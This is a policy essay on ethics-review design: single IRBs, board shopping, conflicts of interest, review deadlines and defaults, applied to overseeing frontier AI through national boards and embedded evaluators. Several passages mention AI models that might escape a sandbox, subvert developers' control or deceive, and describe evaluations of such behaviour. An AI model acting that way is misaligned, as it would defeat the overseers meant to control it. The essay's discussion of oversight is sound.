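Since 25 January 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required most of the multi-site studies it funds to use a single IRB. A similar requirement in the Common Rule took effect on 20 January 2020, according to *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model*, and covers most federally supported research involving more than one American institution. The other institutions sign a reliance agreement accepting the chosen board's decision, but they remain responsible for how their own staff conduct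 the research.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a similar rule for the trials it regulates, many of them privately funded, in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022). The comment period closed that November, according to WCG's *Demystifying FDA Processes*. In February 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations section on cooperative research still allowed institutions to share a review but did not require it.

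The NIH tested the single-IRB model in a trial of influenza vaccines for heart patients. *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model* reports that 13 sites relying on an outside board waited a mean of 81 days for approval, against 121 days at the site that kept its own review. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants to reform IRBs, cites this as a 33% improvement, but the comparison is with a single hospital, which might have been slow for other reasons. The 81-day mean was about 21% shorter than a published average of 103 days for academic medical centres. The single-IRB model cost more than the estimates for local review.

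A trial of blood pressure treatment in pregnancy offers a slightly better comparison. Martin, Allman and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes of shared institutional review board*, surveyed seven sites that shared a board and 38 that used their own. The median approval took 41 days with the shared board and 56 with local boards, and the shared board asked for one change, compared with four for local boards. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only seven sites in one group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

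Even a real saving of 15 days would be a small part of the time it takes to start a trial. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* found that sites in nine cardiovascular trials took a median of 255 days from receiving the protocol to enrolling their first participant.

Reliance agreements can also cause delays. In one privately funded study, sites that used a standard national agreement had the longest median waits, according to *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study*. Some of the delay may come from learning a new system. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a trial in which the first approval under a reliance arrangement took 11 months, but approval at each later hospital took about a month.

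Many institutions also kept reviewing studies that they had handed to another board. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop of people who run or oversee the system. Participants reported that most institutions relying on another board still required an internal review, which was sometimes equivalent to a full IRB review. Some of this is reasonable, because a hospital has to know whether its pharmacy can handle a drug and whether its staff are competent to run the study. But some hospitals also repeated the ethical assessment that they had agreed to leave to the other board.

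The American rules also treat risky and simple studies much the same. Green and colleagues note that most institutions approve expedited research in under two weeks, so arranging for several of them to rely on one board can take more work than separate reviews. A central AI reviewer would make the same mistake if it insisted on handling low-risk projects that a university could approve in a few days.

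People still disagree about whether the American rules worked. In *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, Pearce (2026) says that Min-Fu Tsan, who analysed the veterans' hospital audits, claimed the Common Rule's requirement eliminated delays from multiple boards. Pearce disputes that claim. He is right that issuing a rule does not prove that it works, but the workshop report he quotes against Tsan records the opinions of invited experts and does not measure delays.

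### Letting researchers choose their board

The Institute for Progress wants to let researchers choose their review board. Independent IRBs, which are mostly commercial, already review studies for a fee. Their share of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. University researchers with federal grants can rarely use them, because their universities require them to use the in-house board.

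Under the proposal, a university would set general conditions in advance, such as accreditation, and have to accept any registered board that met them. It could still decline to host a study if, for instance, it lacked the staff or a biosafety approval. It could not refuse on ethical grounds, but it could complain to federal regulators, who would pause the study while they considered the complaint.

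The proposal would also stop universities from paying for their boards out of indirect costs, the part of a grant that covers overhead. In-house review currently looks free to researchers, while an outside board charges them a fee. If both charged the grant directly, researchers could compare them on price and speed.

The Institute's most striking case is a rare-disease study that took two and a half years to be approved, even though it used only stored samples. The university sent the researchers to its own application writer, who took six months to write a first draft. An independent board that later saw an anonymised description thought the study would almost certainly be exempt, and estimated that its review would take about seven days and cost $1,105.

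That estimate came from a business describing its own service. The Institute's broader comparison of review times is also weak, because it compares one veterans' hospital's record from 2009–2011 with one independent board's published times. The Institute has better evidence on price. For initial review, 44 research universities charged companies fees similar to those of three independent boards, although the independent boards charged more for continuing review.

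### Whether boards would compete on leniency

A board that depends on applicants' fees has a reason to please them. In the incentive model, this would increase b, the reviewer's loss from blocking a safe project, because the reviewer would risk losing a customer rather than just getting an angry email. That might correct some of the excessive caution about harmless surveys, but it would also make reviewers more lenient with dangerous work.

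GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, sent three independent boards a fake study of a fictitious medical device. Two rejected it, but Coast IRB approved it unanimously. According to BioWorld, a congressman told a hearing that nobody at Coast had looked at the application's supporting data, which did not exist.

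The test shows how a company could shop for a board, since a real company with the same bad proposal would have needed only Coast's approval. It doesn't show that commercial boards are worse than university boards, because GAO did not send the study to any university.

Shopping for a review board is dangerous even if every board is honest. Suppose each board has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous study, and their mistakes are independent. A researcher who can try five boards has a 41% chance of getting the study approved. A register of past applications would help if every board had to read earlier rejections before deciding. The Institute's draft amendments to the Common Rule do not require this.

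In an anecdotal account quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander, a clinical researcher wrote that small trial sites switch between commercial boards when reviews are slow, and that these boards ask fewer questions. But the same researcher described a doctor who left patients' liver tests unread for months during a trial of a risky drug. The hospital's own board, which had taken an extra six months to approve the study there, merely acknowledged the report of this lapse. Slower review may therefore not protect patients any better.

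The Institute replies that all boards must follow the same federal rules, and that a failed audit can put an independent board out of business. Coast did close after the scandal, but exposing it took an undercover operation. The federal office that polices the boards has about 30 employees and a budget of $9 million, according to a comment by Simon Whitney on Alexander's blog. The Institute wants more compliance staff and more random inspections, so its claim that the reforms need "no new bureaucracy" is a little too optimistic. Choice of board is reasonable for low-risk studies, where a lenient decision does little harm. For dangerous studies, it would require much better inspection than the boards have now.

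### Three arrangements for frontier AI

AI projects could end up with as many reviewers as a hospital trial. Suppose a Californian company asks an Illinois university to test whether its unreleased model can help design viruses. The company's safety committee and the university's biosafety committee might both examine the project. California, New York and Illinois could each require documents about the model, the EU's rules might apply if European staff used it, and a federal evaluator might want to run its own tests. The state laws mostly require disclosure, so for now the duplication is mainly paperwork, but it would be a far greater burden if every reviewer could veto the project.

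Governments could reduce the duplication in three ways:

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One national board | Scarce experts work in one place | Its mistakes and delays affect everyone |
| Mutual recognition, where one approval is valid in several places | No repeated reviews | Developers pick the most lenient reviewer |
| Licensed private reviewers | Capacity can grow with demand | Reviewers depend on the companies they judge |

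#### One national board

OpenAI proposed something close to a national board in June 2026. Its blueprint would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, the main evaluator of frontier models, and would displace state laws on the same risks. Under the plan, CAISI could not block a release, so it would have less power than an IRB.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines the plan for the Institute for Security and Technology. She points out that only about five frontier laboratories exist, so government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. The government also has classified intelligence and secure computers, though it lacks the skilled staff and access to models it would need. Methods for measuring some of the worst risks, including loss of control, do not exist yet.

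#### Mutual recognition

*Mutual recognition* worked in Latvia during the brain injury study, where the other centres accepted the first centre's approval. This makes sense for hospital studies, because a local board's mistake mostly affects local patients. But a dangerous AI model could harm people anywhere, so every country that recognised the others' approvals would depend on the most lenient reviewer among them.

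Governments could instead share evidence and still make their own decisions. A developer would run one set of tests and file one report, which California, Washington and Brussels would each assess. The National Academies committee would simplify grant applications in the same way, with one biographical statement that every federal agency accepts. Sharing evidence would still take work because, as Khan notes, the state laws, the EU's code and CAISI use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats.

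#### Licensed private reviewers

Private reviewers would have a worse incentive problem in AI than in medicine. A commercial IRB that handles thousands of studies loses little income when one applicant leaves, but a firm that reviews all five frontier laboratories would lose a fifth of its income if one of them left. The regulator should therefore assign the reviewers and pay them from a levy on the industry. This would give up the price competition that the Institute for Progress wants for IRBs, but a frontier developer can easily afford the fee.

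### The costs of relying on one reviewer

According to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*, Coast had to transfer about 300 active trials when it closed, and other boards were available to take them. If a sole national AI board lost its funding or its best staff, nobody else would be ready to do its work.

Companies would also have only one body to influence. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with the firms it measures. Khan warns that when a regulator can revise its own standards, whoever has the most technical expertise can keep swaying it. In AI, the party with the most expertise will often be a developer.

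A single board's errors could also go unchallenged. If it trusted a flawed test for dangerous capabilities, it would repeat the mistake with every model. A second reviewer could help with the few projects that need full review. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous projects and wrongly objects to 5% of harmless ones. If either can stop a project and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1% of the dangerous projects but stop almost 10% of the harmless ones. Stopping more harmless projects is worth it when reviewing an agent that could escape onto the internet, but clearly not when reviewing a new optimiser.

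The benefit would be much smaller if both teams used the same tests, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. The second team should design its own tests and reach a conclusion before it sees the first team's report. The developer should not choose either team.

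## Finding expert reviewers without conflicts of interest

Reviewers need to understand the work and have nothing to gain from the outcome. The Common Rule tries to ensure both. It requires a board to have at least five members with "varying backgrounds", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020). The Energy Department's version, reproduced in FindLaw's *IRB membership*, bars members from reviewing any project in which they have a conflicting interest, except to give the board information. The member from outside the institution cannot have an immediate relative who works there. A board that lacks expertise may invite a specialist, but the specialist cannot vote.

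A review board meeting needs a majority of the members, including a nonscientist. Without that person the board is "dead in the water", according to *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*, from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences. The attendance rule doesn't require an expert in any particular field, so a board could have a quorum for a brain implant trial without a neurologist in the room.

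One board may cover anthropology, genetics and computer science, so most of its members will lack expertise in the subject of most applications. This was one of Haggerty's complaints about Canadian boards.

### Why unskilled reviewers ask for more paperwork

A reviewer who cannot judge an experiment can still find problems in the application, such as a missing signature or a consent form that is too long. Asking for another document is safe for her because it leaves a record of diligence and the researcher does the work.

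The earlier model of the reviewer's incentives shows why lack of skill makes this worse. The reviewer in that model objected to any project with more than about a 0.1% chance of harm. Suppose that 1% of projects are dangerous and, for simplicity, that every dangerous project would cause harm. If an expert who classifies 95% of both kinds correctly judges a project harmless, it has only about a 0.05% chance of being dangerous, so she approves it. If the reviewer classifies only 60% of both kinds correctly, a project she judges harmless still has about a 0.7% chance of being dangerous, so she objects to every project.

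More forms rarely improve a reviewer's judgement of an experiment. She may eventually give in and approve a project once the file is complete, which would let dangerous projects through along with harmless ones.

Something similar may have happened in Washington in mid-2026. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, described in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* how the government restricted the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that officials did not know which safety standards would satisfy them, so they would refuse any request for a general release. OpenAI had an obvious interest in faster releases, but Ball accepted that the risks were serious. He complained that nobody he knew in the administration had experience with frontier AI.

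### Where the experts work

Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. The second claim is hard to measure, but Ziosi and colleagues also say in their Carnegie Endowment report that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise.

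That report's contributors show how small this field is. By the time it came out in November 2026, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser (Ball) to OpenAI. A third writer worked for the nonprofit Transluce, which announced three days after the report appeared that it had agreed to assess OpenAI's internal tests.

Many experts who work at AI companies own shares in them. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $20,000 if a review delayed a product and cut the company's value by 1%. An expert who owns no shares may still hope to get a job at the company.

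The government has little money to attract these people. The ordinary federal pay scale ends just below $200,000, while frontier developers can pay experienced researchers several times as much. CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each specialist cost $250,000 in salary and overheads, CAISI's entire budget would cover 40 people, with nothing left for computing.

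CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026 after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* story cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Ball writes that the dismissed director had experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic and lasted only a few days. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of CAISI's parent institute took over as acting director in July. By November the centre still had no permanent director.

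By then the government had renamed the centre CAISSI, the final "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence", and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked for CAISSI officials to report to it informally. The administration also planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters think this could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics worry that officials could soften its findings to please the industry, a conflict of interest that rules about shareholdings would not prevent.

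### Remedies from other fields

#### Recusal, disclosure and waivers

Recusal is easy when a board has plenty of members, but harder in a field with about five frontier developers. An assessor who owns shares in one of them should not review that company. She shouldn't review its rivals either, because she could profit by delaying them. She would have to sell her shares before reviewing any of these companies, but employees of a private company can often sell only when the company arranges it.

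American law bars federal officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, including those that affect a company they are negotiating a job with. The FDA can waive this ban for outside experts on its advisory committees when the need for their expertise outweighs the risk from the conflict. These committees vote on questions about new drugs, but the agency makes the decision.

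Two studies of those votes are fairly reassuring. In a 2006 *JAMA* paper, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. Someone disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, yet only about 1% of members stepped aside. Excluding the conflicted voters would usually have made the count less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed which side had the majority.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study in the *Milbank Quarterly* covered 1,379 members over 15 years. It found that the type of tie mattered a great deal:

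| Member's financial tie | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with members who had no ties |
|---|---|
| To the drug's sponsor only | 1.5 times |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | No significant difference |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 5 times |

If a member with no ties were 50% likely to support the sponsor, these odds would make a member with ties only to the sponsor 60% likely to do so, and a member on the sponsor's advisory board 83% likely. The ties may not have caused the votes, since companies may hire advisers who already like their drugs. Even so, it would be reasonable to treat someone who has consulted for four AI developers more leniently than someone who advises only the company under review. That leniency is harder to justify for rules that affect the whole industry, because all four developers might want weak ones.

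#### Company engineers who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own engineers do much of the work of certifying aircraft. These engineers know the aircraft better than any outsider could. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that ending this delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

These engineers also depend on the manufacturer for their careers. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the House transportation committee obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing engineers with this authority, in which 39% reported perceiving undue pressure. The committee also found that several of these engineers knew about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software failure later involved in the crashes. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test. In 2020 Congress required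 the FAA to approve the engineers itself and prohibited managers from interfering with them.

Delegation works for routine checks with a clear right answer, such as whether a developer has encrypted its model weights. Letting an employee certify that her company's new agent will not escape would be a mistake, because the evidence is ambiguous and a truthful "no" could delay the launch.

#### Secondments and cooling-off periods

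A secondment lets an expert work in government for a year or two and then return to her job. The National Science Foundation has long borrowed university scientists to help run its grant programmes, and bars them from handling applications from their own universities. Borrowing scientists keeps the agency's knowledge current, though its inspector general has found that they cost more than permanent staff.

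The federal law behind these exchanges covers universities, state governments and certain nonprofits, but not ordinary companies. That limit is sensible for AI, because an OpenAI engineer on secondment would be helping to regulate the company she would return to, whereas a professor's decisions would hardly affect her university.

Cooling-off periods address the conflict of interest that arises when reviewers may later work for the companies they review. In a 2018 study of US patent examiners, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that the extra leniency appeared to produce worse patents. Senior federal bank examiners must already wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised.

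A similar rule for AI would discourage some good applicants, especially young researchers who want to move between government and industry. The regulator could pay employees during the wait, since a year's federal salary is a small price for removing the temptation to please a future employer. It could also limit the rule to companies that the employee had personally reviewed.

#### Fees and outside consultants

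Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the agency commits to targets for review times. The fees allowed the agency to hire many more scientists, and they now cover well over half the cost of reviewing human drugs. But the agency negotiates its targets with the industry every five years, so the companies have a say in how their reviewers work.

A levy on AI developers could be easier to protect from such bargaining if Congress set the amount. Matching the British budget would take about $70 million more a year, or $14 million from each of five developers. The money would still not raise salaries to the companies' level, but it could buy computing power and increase pay for a few dozen specialists.

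Hiring consultants is faster than building an agency, but people may distrust their findings if the companies under review choose them. In 2011 federal regulators ordered mortgage companies to pay independent consultants to look for wrongful foreclosures. The consultants' bills had reached roughly $2 billion by early 2013, when regulators replaced most of the reviews with a settlement. Critics objected to the cost, and they also doubted the findings because the companies had chosen the consultants, subject to the regulators' approval.

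The IRB rule on invited specialists is better. A consultant can explain whether a test for pathogen design is any good without voting on the project, so any past connection she has with the company matters less.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. The companies hope to solve the problem of expertise by letting independent specialists examine the evidence.

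Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as the first group with this access. METR has six people at Anthropic, with company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information from its reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

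Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and groups at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at that level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR also keeps its work there separate, so even colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

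OpenAI announced four assessors in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The four have fairly narrow assignments:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
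- **Transluce** has six weeks to assess OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **METR** is looking at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Goodfire** is analysing the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

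In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is a useful safeguard, though readers would know only that something was missing.

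#### How independent the evaluators are

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, who cannot audit people they have dated or lived with.

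METR deserves credit for being open about these ties, but the criticism is largely right about authority. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. AI companies choose their evaluators, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its federal examiners. Reuters reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Hatheway adds that METR has received computing credits from the companies it works with.

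Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR can see things that a fully independent outsider could not, and it can publish unwelcome conclusions. Evaluators like METR are better understood as informed witnesses than as regulators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

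#### Registering auditors

A public register could make it easier to see who is qualified to judge these systems. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before doing audits required by state law, and would let people report misconduct. Illinois may need something similar, since its annual audits of large developers begin in 2028.

Registration alone guarantees little. In the investigation that exposed Coast IRB, the GAO also registered a fictitious review board with the federal health department. A register of AI auditors would be more useful if it listed each auditor's past employers, shareholdings and income from each developer, and if the state tested a sample of their audits. But it would not create new experts, and the paperwork might be harder for a small nonprofit than for a large accounting firm.

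### Different rules for assessors and decision-makers

Strict independence rules exclude many of the people who know the most. Suppose 500 people could competently assess a frontier training plan, and 400 of them work for frontier developers. Of the other 100, 40 own shares in a developer and another 30 left one within the past two years. A regulator that bars all three groups has 30 candidates, most of whom already have jobs. If it instead requires people to sell their shares and lets those who recently left a developer review other companies, it has up to 100 candidates. But if it also lets current employees judge their own company's work, the public has little reason to trust the result.

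The rules don't have to be the same for everyone, because the jobs are different:

| Role | Main requirement | Conflict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company engineer | Detailed knowledge of the system | Gives evidence but never votes |
| Technical assessor | Ability to find failures that the company missed | No shares in developers; past jobs disclosed; no review of a recent employer |
| Decision-maker | No personal stake in the answer | No shares, current consulting or job talks; a cooling-off period afterwards |
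| Member from outside the field | Willingness to question the experts | No ties to AI companies |

Conflict-of-interest rules can be somewhat looser for technical assessors because other people can check their work. If an assessor reports that a model could not escape from its sandbox, a second team can run the test again. A decision to accept a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe is a judgement about whose safety to put at stake. No one can check that judgement by repeating an experiment, so the person who makes it should have no financial interest in the outcome.

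The weakness of this division is that a decision-maker who doesn't understand the evidence may simply adopt the assessor's opinion, in which case the less independent person has made the decision. At least one voting member should therefore be able to read the technical report and ask for another test. It should be possible to find one or two such people for a small national panel, even if it would be unrealistic to find them at every university.

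For the frontier agent that trains its successor, company engineers would explain the safeguards and two teams of assessors would try to break them. A panel of perhaps five officials, at least one with technical training, would then decide whether the experiment could start. The teams would report any disagreement to the panel in writing, so that the officials could not use an apparent consensus to excuse their decision. For fine-tuning on BDL-1 data, review by a single specialist with no stake in the project would be enough.

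## Deadlines and permission by default

A researcher whose project goes to a specialist or a panel needs to know when she will get an answer, and what happens if she doesn't get one. Legislators often deal with slow reviewers by setting a shot clock, a fixed time limit on the decision. Its effect depends mostly on what follows when the time runs out:

- Under a **target**, nothing follows. The reviewer is late and the applicant keeps waiting.
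- Under a **default to proceed**, the applicant may start work if the reviewer has not objected.
- Under a **default to refuse**, the application fails, and the applicant must appeal or begin again.

The US Constitution provides for both approval and refusal by default. If the president neither signs nor vetoes a bill within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned in the meantime, in which case it fails. In France, two months of silence from a public authority used to count as refusal in most cases. A 2013 law made silence count as consent, with a long list of exceptions.

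Legislators can also penalise the reviewer for missing a deadline and leave the application undecided. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* treats nonbinding time frames, hard deadlines and penalties for missing them as separate tools. People harmed by a delay can sue only over an action the law requires the agency to take. A court will usually order the agency to decide, without telling it what to decide.

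### Defaults in use

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States sends the FDA its animal data, manufacturing details and trial plan. It may begin the trial 30 days after the agency receives them, unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold". The agency can do so if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. An IRB must still approve the trial. In a 2016 paper, Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser of the FDA found that the agency had put about 9% of one year's applications on hold. The review is therefore more than a formality even though trials may proceed by default, but the figure doesn't show whether the other 91% were safe.

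Merger control works in a similar way. Companies planning a large merger notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days. If neither agency makes a "second request" for information, the companies may complete the deal. The agencies make second requests for about 2% of notified mergers in a typical year. They can still sue after the deadline has passed. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, then went to court in 2020 to undo the purchase and lost in 2025.

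The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation has a narrower default. When a company wants to run a trial in several countries, one of them leads the scientific assessment, which normally takes up to 45 days. Each country then has five days to issue its own decision. If a country misses that deadline, the lead country's conclusion becomes its decision, which is known as tacit approval. Tacit approval doesn't apply if the lead country is late, because there is no conclusion to adopt, so a trial can't start without a scientific assessment.

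Nearly all clinical trials in Australia go ahead without a government decision. Under the country's notification scheme, the organisation running a trial notifies the national drug regulator, which does not evaluate the drug first, but an ethics committee and the hospital or other site must approve the trial. The regulator does evaluate some of the riskiest biological treatments in advance. The notification scheme saves a step, but the ethics committee has to find its own scientific expertise.

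Under American rules for cell towers, the default depends on the size of the project. If a city doesn't decide on a minor change to an existing tower within 60 days, the company can declare the permit granted. For a large new tower the limit is 150 days, and a company that gets no answer can only sue, leaving a judge to decide whether to order the permit.

Congress has also abolished a rule that allowed work to proceed by default. From 1976, a manufacturer could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless the agency intervened. Since 2016, the EPA has had to make an explicit finding on every new chemical before production begins, so a manufacturer can no longer proceed just because the 90 days have passed. The GAO reported in 2023 that the agency typically finished fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days.

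### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best-known evidence on whether deadlines make reviewers careless comes from a later stage of regulation, when a company applies to sell a drug. In return for industry fees, the FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. No law requires the agency to meet these deadlines. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

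In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. They counted withdrawals from the market and "black box" warnings, the FDA's most severe kind. The FDA found errors in their data. Carpenter admitted to omitting "four or five" warnings but said that the agency's own records had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected results:

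| | Approved near the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drugs, 1993–2005 | 88 | 226 |
| Later safety problems, as first published | 14% | 3% |
| Later safety problems, corrected | 15% | 5% |

The corrected ratio is still large, at three rather than nearly five. But the estimate is based on about 13 troubled drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 percentage points.

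Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's drug chief, replied that the agency would not approve a drug "if we are not ready" and could always refuse, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Drugs approved close to the deadline included the painkiller Vioxx, which came off the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with data from a longer period. They found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and that these approvals were again followed by more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suspected that deadlines did the most harm to the last stage of a review, when the agency should be settling the drug's label and a plan for managing its risks. They argued that a missed deadline is obvious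 at once and could cost the agency funding, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

One objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they would collect near the deadline and cause more problems later even if the deadline did no harm. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by comparing similar drugs, but that cannot remove differences that nobody recorded. *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, criticized the 2012 analysis. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also written to the journal about the 2008 study, so neither side of the dispute was neutral.

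The link between deadlines and drug safety problems is plausible but not proven, and even if it were proven, deadlines would not necessarily be a mistake. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the benefits of faster decisions could outweigh the harm. In *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2008), Carpenter said he was not asking for deadlines to be abolished. His team preferred "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times.

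These deadlines were also the mildest kind. They are goals that the agency sometimes misses, as Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal* points out. A company also still needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell its drug. If reviewers cut corners even when they had to sign each approval, letting projects proceed by default could be worse, since a rushed reviewer could let a doubtful project through by doing nothing.

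### How reviewers escape a deadline

Reviewers who need more time can often get it without missing a deadline. In a merger case, for example, the agency can issue a second request for information, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have supplied it. Supplying it often takes months. Some companies try to avoid a second request by withdrawing their notification and filing again, which gives the agency another 30 days.

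Reviewers can also declare an application incomplete. A city that does this within 30 days of receiving a cell-tower application pauses its review deadline until the company sends the missing documents. This is reasonable when the engineering drawings are missing, but a busy office could use a trivial omission to gain an extra month.

If neither method is available, a reviewer can refuse as a precaution, and she can often truthfully say that she has not seen enough to judge the risk. Under the earlier incentive model, refusal is likely because she loses little by blocking a safe project. A default to proceed can therefore replace a slow approval with a quick refusal, which is worse for a researcher who then has to start again.

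Some existing rules make these escapes harder. Under the EU regulation, officials normally have ten days to check that a trial application is complete, and the application counts as complete if they raise no objection. A city cannot reject a resubmitted tower application over a document it did not request the first time. The FDA must explain a clinical hold, and once the company has answered every point, the agency must respond within 30 days.

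An office that reviews AI research could have similar limits, such as one pause per application, a single list of everything missing and written reasons for any refusal. It should also publish the total wait, including pauses. If it spends 25 days on a file and pauses the review for another 60, the researcher has waited 85 days, even if the official figure is 25.

### When there is more work than staff

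A deadline does not give reviewers more time. Suppose an office receives 200 submissions a year and each takes 40 hours to review, for a total of 8,000 hours. If its five reviewers can each spend only 1,500 hours a year on reviews, they have 7,500 hours and can finish 187.5 submissions, so the backlog grows by 12.5 submissions a year.

The shortage is only 6%, but it adds up. The office finishes about 15 submissions every 30 days. After about 15 months the backlog is larger than that, and a new submission waits more than 30 days before anyone opens it. A 30-day clock would have different results under each rule:

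| Rule | What happens to the extra work |
|---|---|
| Target | The backlog and the waiting time keep growing |
| Default to proceed | About 12 or 13 projects a year start without a review |
| Default to refuse | About 12 or 13 projects a year fail without a review |
| Any rule, with hurried reviewers | Each submission gets 37.5 hours instead of 40 |

If the office takes files in order, the projects that escape review under a default to proceed would be those that arrived at a busy time, regardless of risk. Hurrying seems the least painful choice, and cutting 2.5 hours may not matter much, but Carpenter and colleagues blame this kind of pressure for the FDA's problems. The pressure gets worse if submissions increase. With 220 a year, each would get only 34 hours.

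The office could hire a sixth reviewer, if it could find one with the right expertise, or narrow its scope. If 20 of the 200 submissions were simple enough for a five-hour check, the total would fall to 7,300 hours, and the backlog would start to shrink. Legislators who set a deadline should therefore estimate how many projects their definitions cover and how long each review takes. If the staff can't do that much work in time, legislators should change the scope or the budget before the deadline takes effect. They should also leave some spare time, because submissions do not arrive evenly through the year.

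### The 30-day window for frontier models

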